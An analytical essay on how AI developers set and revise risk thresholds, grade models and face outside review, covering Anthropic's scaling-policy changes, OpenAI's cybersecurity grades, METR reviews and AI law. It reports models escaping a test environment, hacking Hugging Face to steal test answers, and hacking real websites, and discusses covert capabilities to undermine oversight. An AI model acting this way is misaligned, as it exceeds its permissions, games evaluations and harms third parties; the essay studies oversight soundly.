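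Anthropic also kept changing the thresholds and the consequences of reaching them. The table lists some of these changes, mostly from the log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own leads to more testing and no longer triggers ASL-3 | At the levels first considered, this ability does not call for ASL-3 |
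| October 2024 | Full tests follow six months of improvements to a model instead of three | Frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop theft by sophisticated insiders | The dangers at this level do not depend much on such theft |
| February 2026 | The company drops its commitment to pause, and the threshold for automating a junior researcher's job | One company's restraint may not make the world safer if others carry on |
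| July 2026 | Steady overall progress does not count as crossing the AI research threshold, even if it would be far slower without AI | The threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration |

All of these changes made a requirement easier to meet or harder to trigger. The log also contains changes in the other direction. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs, and in April 2026 it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to oversee the company in the public interest, request outside reviews. Each reason in the table is plausible, but the timing of some changes is awkward. For example, the company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before it announced that the standard applied to a model.

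The July 2026 change shows how much can depend on a threshold's definition. Anthropic treats the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In its example, doubling the speed turns a ninefold yearly gain into an 81-fold one (9 × 9). If the yearly gain would have dropped to threefold without AI's help, but AI keeps it at ninefold, the second test is not met even though AI is contributing much of the progress. Anthropic argues that such a trend may well continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. That is reasonable if the worry is a sudden takeoff, but a company already struggling to keep up with ninefold progress might want a warning too. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

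### What the thresholds did inside Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, has described how the old thresholds affected staff. He speaks for himself, not Anthropic, and he had argued for the change for about a year, so he has a stake in the old policy looking flawed. But his account also includes things a company would normally prefer not to publicize.

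He thinks the policy made Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak, or trick into giving help they should refuse. The main defense was a set of classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Researchers prioritized this work largely because the policy required results. Engineers also had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers without making those systems slow or expensive. Other staff had to handle complaints about harmless requests that the classifiers had blocked, decide which customers could have exemptions, and get the same protection running on partners' platforms.

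The people involved had different managers and priorities and did not all agree about what was dangerous, but the public goal let them act together. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth so much effort, but he is confident the company would not have achieved it without something like the policy. This is good evidence that a threshold can settle a disagreement and reduce a risk even when the score behind it is uncertain.

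Security was a more mixed case. Some staff thought ASL-3 required the company to stop even skilled employees with authorized access from stealing a model, while others thought it required much less. A lot of work went into a few prominent measures, such as limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems. Karnofsky worries that this drew effort away from less glamorous improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks.

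The higher thresholds worked badly. Staff generally understood them to require protection against theft by national governments, and Anthropic's leaders thought models could well reach these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years. Meeting ASL-3 had been difficult but possible, while ASL-4 seemed so far out of reach that staff could only gamble on unlikely solutions or make small improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

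He writes that this distorted the company's assessments of risk. Everyone knew that declaring a model over one of these thresholds could do the company serious damage, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models were below them. He does not think Anthropic made an unreasonable decision, but this would be hard for him to judge, because people under pressure to reach a conclusion often find the arguments for it convincing. The German banks' estimates were biased even though nobody appears to have altered them by hand.

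The Opus 4.6 survey took place under this policy, in the same month as the rewrite. Crossing the junior-researcher threshold would have had only minor consequences for Anthropic, which probably reduced the pressure on the sixteen employees. However, they may also have been thinking of the threshold above it, where the consequences were greater.

### The rewrite and the broken promise

The February 2026 version has two separate lists, which the old policy had combined. The first describes what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections. The second describes what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone. The company also promises regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments".

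Anthropic stated explicitly in its 2023 policy that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind, and critics saw the change as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many people had based important decisions on the old commitments. Others recalled that Anthropic employees had told them for years to treat the thresholds as binding, and had dismissed anyone who predicted that the company would change them when they became inconvenient.

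Karnofsky replies that the company always had the right to revise the policy, and that he would have proposed something far more modest in 2023 if he had expected people to treat it as permanent. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to the policy. Both sides can be right about the wording. A commitment that its author can cancel at any time still has some value, because canceling it is embarrassing, but it is least useful in the situation people wanted it for.

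*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organization GovAI, describes how the escape clause changed. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let Anthropic loosen them if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The commitment to pause was therefore conditional from the start and became more so, but Anthropic did not correct people who believed it was unconditional.

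Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and later used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. Williams and Freund prefer the third option. Their first reaction to the rewrite was negative, and they still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had doubted that the company would ever pause, so they thought less was lost than other critics did.

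Their analysis leaves out the option of keeping the severe consequence and having someone else do the scoring. Karnofsky's evidence shows that a company cannot easily judge its own models when an unfavorable answer would stop its business. That supports using outside assessors as much as it supports weakening the consequences. Anthropic answers that a pause by one company would do little good while competitors carried on, but this is a claim about the value of pausing and doesn't address who should measure the risk. Karnofsky also thinks that a pause on ambiguous evidence would look like crying wolf.

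If the threat of a pause was distorting Anthropic's assessments, its staff should be more willing to report that a model is dangerous now that the rewrite has dropped the commitment to pause. If they keep finding low risk on equally thin evidence, the threat was not the main problem. Even without the commitment, Anthropic later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

### Disputed grades at OpenAI

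People can also accept a grade and then argue about what follows from it. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, it was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI trained it to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that this was not enough. At this level, OpenAI's framework also called for safeguards against misalignment, to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. The group said OpenAI had released the model without them and so had broken a California law that requires developers to follow their own published frameworks.

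OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the extra safeguards applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods (Fortune, 2026). It said it had clarified this in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, and that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy.

OpenAI published the clarification together with the model that benefited from it. Its reading may well be what its staff had meant, and the people who write a rule are usually a good source on its purpose. But the exemption also depended on long-range autonomy, which had no threshold because OpenAI's framework lists it as a subject for research. Outsiders could check the grade against a written definition, but had none for the condition that decided whether the safeguards applied.

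A more serious dispute followed in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken out of a closed test environment. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI had graded GPT-5.6 as High, but several experts said in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…* (Nolan, 2026) that the episode appeared to match Critical, the grade at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development.

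It was not certain that the attack met the definition. A model can meet it in two ways. The first is to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels". The second is to carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction, with no condition about severity. Tyler Johnson, the founder of the Midas Project, thought that a plain reading covered the attack, but he acknowledged that the flaws the models used might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the grade. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

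The attack also weakened OpenAI's position in the earlier dispute. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so Johnson asked where the safeguards for long-range autonomy were now.

Thirteen days after the article appeared, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Its own tests may have led it to that finding regardless of the criticism. It then restricted some of its work on the model, so the threshold had consequences. But the promised halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards that a Critical model needs, so the company largely controls both whether a halt begins and how long it lasts.

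### Designs that resist distortion

A precautionary default changes which side benefits from doubt. Suppose a team thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If the company requires safeguards only when a crossing is proven, the team can leave the evidence weak and carry on. Under a precautionary default, the company requires safeguards unless the team can rule out a crossing, so the team has to improve the evidence or accept the safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have both acted under rules of this kind.

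The default does not reduce what the company stands to lose. It worked for ASL-3 because Anthropic could afford the safeguards. If the same 30% estimate would trigger a pause of several years, the team would be under great pressure to lower it to 3%, or to interpret the threshold so that the model clearly falls below it.

Karnofsky proposes attaching consequences that are ambitious but achievable. This fits his evidence well, since staff worked hard on jailbreaks and drifted on ASL-4. But an achievable safeguard may be far too weak for the danger. Anthropic tries to address this by keeping its list for the whole industry, so that readers can see the gap between what it does and what it thinks would be safe. The list helps only if someone with power over the industry adopts it.

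Consequences could also rise in small steps. Suppose crossing a line costs a company $500 million. A team whose model scores just above the line can save the company $500 million by finding a reason to lower the score slightly. If the company instead adds $50 million of safeguards at each of ten levels, a slight change in the score saves $50 million at most. The German results support this, because the banks' bias was worst where a small change in the estimate made the biggest difference to the requirement. But smaller steps would require more thresholds, and developers already find it hard to define two or three.

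Using separate assessors removes part of the motive to distort scores. At JPMorgan, the office that was over its limit produced the new model, and a team with no stake in that office's trades would have been more likely to question a figure that halved overnight. Assessors who depend on the company's goodwill may not be separate enough. Those who review only the method can miss what happens when people use it, as the German supervisors did. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact in most cases.

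The bank cases also suggest ways to detect distortion. Behn and colleagues could measure it because some of the banks' estimates had no consequences. An AI developer could ask a second group to grade each model privately, with nothing depending on the answer, and compare the two sets of grades over time. When it changes a threshold or a test, it could keep applying the old version for a year and publish both results. Doing this at JPMorgan would have exposed the gap between the $67 million and $129 million figures much sooner. Reviewers could also compare grades with decisions that reveal what a company believes, as the banks' interest rates did. If a company grades a model as unable to do a junior researcher's job but has stopped hiring junior researchers, reviewers have reason to recheck the grade.

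## Legitimacy: risk reports, outside reviewers and regulators

Outsiders can rarely rerun an AI developer's tests, so they must decide on other grounds whether to accept its risk scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic has published long reports defending its scores and has let METR comment on them. California and the European Union now require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks. These reports, reviews and rules can expose a weak score, but they can also lead people to trust a score that nobody has tested.

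### Sound procedure and good appearances

The sociologist Mark Suchman defined legitimacy in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) as a general perception that an organization's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the standards of the people around it. An organization can therefore break those standards and keep its legitimacy as long as nobody notices.

According to Suchman, people may approve of an organization because they like its results, respect its methods, or recognize the departments and job titles they expect a responsible organization to have. He thought methods matter most when results are hard to observe. AI developers are an extreme case because a year without a catastrophe is little evidence that a risk grade of "low" was right, so they have to win approval mainly through their methods.

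One way to judge those methods is to ask what the company would have published if its model had been dangerous. The company has earned acceptance through sound procedure if its tests would have gone badly and it would have reported a higher risk grade, and through appearances if it would have published much the same report and grade. Readers can't easily tell which, because the report could be long and technical and carry a respected reviewer's name in either case.

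In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained that organizations adopt the formal procedures society expects because these bring support and money. Following the procedures strictly would often get in the way of the work, so organizations keep their daily work separate from them, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers avoid checking too closely whether the procedures are followed, and people assume that their colleagues are acting in good faith. An AI developer would fit this description if one team wrote careful risk reports while other teams trained and released models without using the reports.

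Anthropic disclosed a possible example in August 2026. Since May 2025 it had deployed models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. But until April 2026 the filters did not run on a large body of contractors' conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company's February 2026 risk report, published during that period, therefore described a safeguard that was not running on part of its traffic. Anthropic revised one of the report's verdicts in August.

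Meyer and Rowan's theory fits the gap better than it fits the disclosure, because a company that wanted only to keep up appearances would have had little reason to publish the mistake. Mowshowitz, a skeptic of such documents, concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August report revealed a lot of information the company did not have to disclose, some of it alarming.

### A formula filled with words

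In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed Anthropic's summer 2025 models as a trial run for possible future obligations. They described the risk that a model's own actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Under its current policy, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months.

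Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The case on misalignment is the most formal. Anthropic defines the total risk as the expected catastrophic harm that remains after its safeguards, and divides most of it among three kinds of misalignment. The first is misalignment that Anthropic already has reason to think exists. The other two are unknown: pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a broad range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in situations narrow enough for testing to miss.

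For each kind, Anthropic multiplies three terms and then adds the results:

Risk = sum of (probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop)

It adds two further terms, one for routes to catastrophe outside the eight it examined and one for misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose.

Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity. It is true by definition, but it helps to estimate the risk only if someone can measure the terms. Anthropic describes them in words, calling unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", the expected harm from known misalignment "low", and harm from pervasive misalignment "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

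These words do not appear to have numerical definitions. Anthropic defines its types of misalignment and harm with some care, but none of the definitions that Mowshowitz discusses gives a probability for "low" or "unlikely", whereas the UN's climate panel gives probabilities for its own terms. Anthropic nevertheless says its risk reports "quantify risk".

The table shows how much the missing definitions matter. It measures harm in catastrophes, so 0.01 means a 1% chance of one. The numbers are invented, but each column uses a defensible reading of the same words.

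| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's grades | Lenient reading | Cautious reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Exists; expected harm low; likely to be mitigated | 1 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001 | 1 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely; no grade for harm; somewhat likely to be mitigated | 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.00003 | 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.011 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm low; likely to be mitigated | 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001 | 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 |
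| Total | | About 1 in 20,000 | About 1 in 58 |

The totals differ by a factor of about 345. Two readers could accept every claim in the argument and still disagree about whether anyone should run the model.

The terms also depend on one another. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight without getting caught. The company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Suppose the risk is 1 in 20,000 if the claim is true and 1 in 58 if it is false, with a 10% chance that it is false. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.00005 + 0.1 × 0.01725, or about 1 in 565. More than 97% of that comes from the case where the claim is false, so that claim deserves far more of a reader's time than the rest of the formula.

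Anthropic can reasonably defend describing risk in words instead of numbers. Nobody knows the probability of a kind of misalignment that nobody has observed, so a figure such as 0.3% would clearly be false precision. Wide ranges would avoid that problem, but they might also show that the evidence is compatible with a risk the company would not want to call low.

Even without numbers, the report's structure makes its argument much easier to challenge than the word "low" alone would be. Mowshowitz could accept the claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely and reject the claim that its harm would probably be mitigated, since a company that has failed to notice a problem is unlikely to have fixed it. He also rejected the claim that the eight routes to catastrophe are enough, because a company's preparation for the dangers on its own list shows little about how it would cope with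 others.

### From "very low" to "low"

The August report raised the grade for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, in one evaluation Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

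Anthropic set the new grade by judgment rather than by the formula. It wrote that its claims implied a "very low" risk from the routes it had examined, but that it chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz agreed with the choice but noticed that the arithmetic required it anyway. Anthropic had graded the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low", and the total risk could not be lower than that.

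The size of the change is unclear, because "low" could mean twice as much risk as "very low" or a hundred times as much. The two reports may also rate slightly different dangers, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February uses the term "sabotage" and the August report uses "misalignment in high-stakes settings".

Anthropic did at least raise a score after bad news, as we would expect if it wanted the score to be accurate. But the increase placed little burden on the company. Its rules for risk reports impose extra duties when it finds that industry-wide risk is high and argues that its own models add little to that risk. If this argument plays a major part in the decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The rules impose no such duties when a score moves from "very low" to "low".

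Anthropic's later behavior suggests more concern than its risk grade of "low" does. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that by late September both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing one kind of training to improve safety, and Anthropic has since delayed the training of its next model. The grade and the delays may be consistent, because the August report grades only the models Anthropic had in July, while the delays are mostly about future models. Still, Anthropic's training schedule was a better guide to how worried the company was than its risk grade.

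### What METR found in October

METR's review of the misalignment section appeared on October 20. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with "low" as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher.

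This criticism is serious because, if Anthropic's methods might not detect a higher risk, the company might have reported "low" even for a dangerous model.

METR agreed that the risk was "low" because the models' capabilities were limited, and that reason will stop applying as models improve. Good safeguards might keep the risk low even then. The report covers models as of July 15, and METR's review came out 97 days later, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5. A reader who saw in October that METR agreed with "low" could easily have applied the grade to models that neither document covered.

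METR also found that the public version of the report gave too favorable an impression. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could not have discovered this, which is probably the best argument for giving reviewers private access.

In the spring, METR had similarly agreed with the grade in the February report's section on automated research but rejected the argument for it. In both cases, METR's agreement is some evidence that the grade was right, but it does little to support the process behind it.

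METR came closer to open disagreement two weeks later, on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

That threshold probably also determines when Anthropic must get an outside review. Anthropic requires a full external review only if its report covers a model it judges to have crossed the AI research threshold and the public version omits information a reasonable outside researcher would need. If METR means the same threshold, Anthropic decided, by its own reading of a borderline score, whether anyone had to check that score. METR reviewed it anyway, but Anthropic had not committed to allowing this. Mowshowitz reports that the Long-Term Benefit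 Trust had not used its power to request a review of the August report.

### Who controls what the reviewer can publish

The terms of METR's work changed considerably within a few weeks. The table compares its two reviews of the August report with the procedure for a full external review in Anthropic's policy.

| Review | Evidence available to the reviewer | Anthropic's control over publication |
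|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, October 20 | The internal version of the risk report only | Could veto the review or redact any part of it |
| Automated research, November 5 | The private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had, and whether its findings depended on it |
| Full external review under the policy | A private version with only legally necessary redactions; answers to follow-up questions expected | Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like |

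Jurkovic and colleagues described their October review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything, and METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions while the company reviewed the draft. The veto still matters because a company can affect the public record by blocking whole reviews, without altering a word. If reviewers write ten reviews, three of them damning, and the company blocks two of those three, the public sees eight reviews with only one damning, even though every sentence in them is honest. Anthropic let METR's critical October review appear, which is good evidence about how it used the veto in this case but doesn't guarantee that it will let the next critical review appear.

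The new terms removed that problem. Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and would get company hardware and office space. Akinai (2026), in the Japanese newspaper *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*, reports that the company cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

Greater access, however, also meant that more of the evidence was confidential. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company worried about a race has good reason to withhold such information, but doing so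 also serves its commercial interests. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Because readers can't weigh it themselves, they mostly have to trust METR, rather than Anthropic, for these conclusions.

Some people think METR has not earned that trust. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

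Anthropic's policy bars individual reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or who are relatives, partners or housemates of its staff, but it does not bar friends. Gyges's complaint about authority is harder to answer. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Even with legal powers, supervisors approved the German banks' models that understated the risk of default.

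METR's criticisms of Anthropic weaken the case against METR's independence. It has twice rejected Anthropic's arguments, corrected the company's summary of its staff survey and questioned whether a threshold had been crossed. But it has agreed with the overall grade each time, and most people will remember the grade rather than the criticisms.

### A grade that a test can contradict

OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity is easier to check because it describes what a model can do. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that testers use as a target. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted any way to break in. Both models compromised it without human help in every completed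 run and did original security research along the way. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both.

The test could have cast doubt on OpenAI's grade of Critical. OpenAI's definition of Critical includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human involvement, which would have been harder to apply to a model that failed repeatedly on one such network. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had graded one step lower at "High", never succeeded. The institute ran the test on its own network, and the results separated the models in the same way as OpenAI's grades.

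The result has limits. The models ran without safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. One network also can't represent "many" well-defended systems. A failure would have been weaker evidence than a success, because a model that fails one test may pass another. The test measured capability, so it doesn't show how likely a damaging attack is with OpenAI's safeguards in place.

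Anthropic's "low" risk grade has no comparable test. A catastrophe would be strong evidence against it, but the absence of one is consistent with a yearly risk of either 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 58. Some of the claims that support the grade are easier to test, particularly those about what the models can do. Cotra argues more broadly that AI companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She worries that people are planning to audit safety before they have agreed on how to measure it. For example, developers publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them.

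### What the law asks for

Neither of the main laws requires a developer to state a probability. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show compliance by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused.

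Companies that sign the code's chapter on safety and security agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. They may do this in numbers, in words or in a mixture. The code gives three examples of an acceptable estimate:

- a single verbal score, such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a verbal risk matrix, such as an "unlikely" probability combined with a "high" impact
- a numerical matrix, with a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros

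A regulator would learn far more from the last than from the first, but the code accepts either. It is stricter about thresholds, requiring companies to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what models can do. Companies can therefore comply by measuring capability carefully and describing the resulting risk in one word, which is roughly what most of them already did.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses on disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, use outside assessors and manage risks from models used inside the company. When they release a new model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk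 and state how far third parties were involved. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

A law that holds companies to their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic, like OpenAI, keeps its legal compliance document separate from its main safety policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes criticism from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who called Anthropic's compliance framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal use of its models. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. A company can have an honest reason to keep two documents when the law and its own policy define terms differently. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, while Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic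 risk" for threats such as human extinction or the destabilization of global systems. But separate documents also make decoupling easier, because the commitments the state can enforce need not be the ones that guide the company's work.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Vague grades such as "low" are legally safer under this rule, because it would be hard to prove one false without first establishing what it meant.

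### Testing a score or lending it credit

Outside review has made Anthropic's documents more accurate. After METR read the February 11 version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic sent METR a revised version on March 3, and METR expected the public text to change in the same way. METR also told the public that the nonpublic evidence was less reassuring than the public evidence. A company concerned only with appearances would have had good reason to refuse METR's review.

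Review has done much less to improve the grades themselves. When METR and Anthropic both call a risk "low", neither says how low, so their estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred without either knowing it. Their agreement still settles the question for practical purposes, as a yellow square on a risk map does. It also gives the grade more legitimacy than the argument for it deserves, since METR found that argument inadequate. Anthropic says it wants reviewers' judgments to "carry significant weight in the eyes of the public", and most readers will give that weight to the one-word conclusion.

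Power worried that people feel reassured when somebody has checked the paperwork. That worry applies more directly to another part of Anthropic's policy. About once a year, the company will commission a third party to assess whether it followed its main procedures, a review limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". METR's reviews are more valuable because they address the substance.

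Anthropic and METR could make "low" easier to test without predicting catastrophes. Each could privately write down the range of probabilities it means by "low", and they could then publish the two ranges together. Each could also forecast smaller events, such as how many serious incidents Anthropic will discover before its next report, including old ones it had missed. Before the August report appeared, a search turned up three cases of hacking that nobody at Anthropic had noticed at the time. A forecast made in February would have shown whether the company expected to find such cases.
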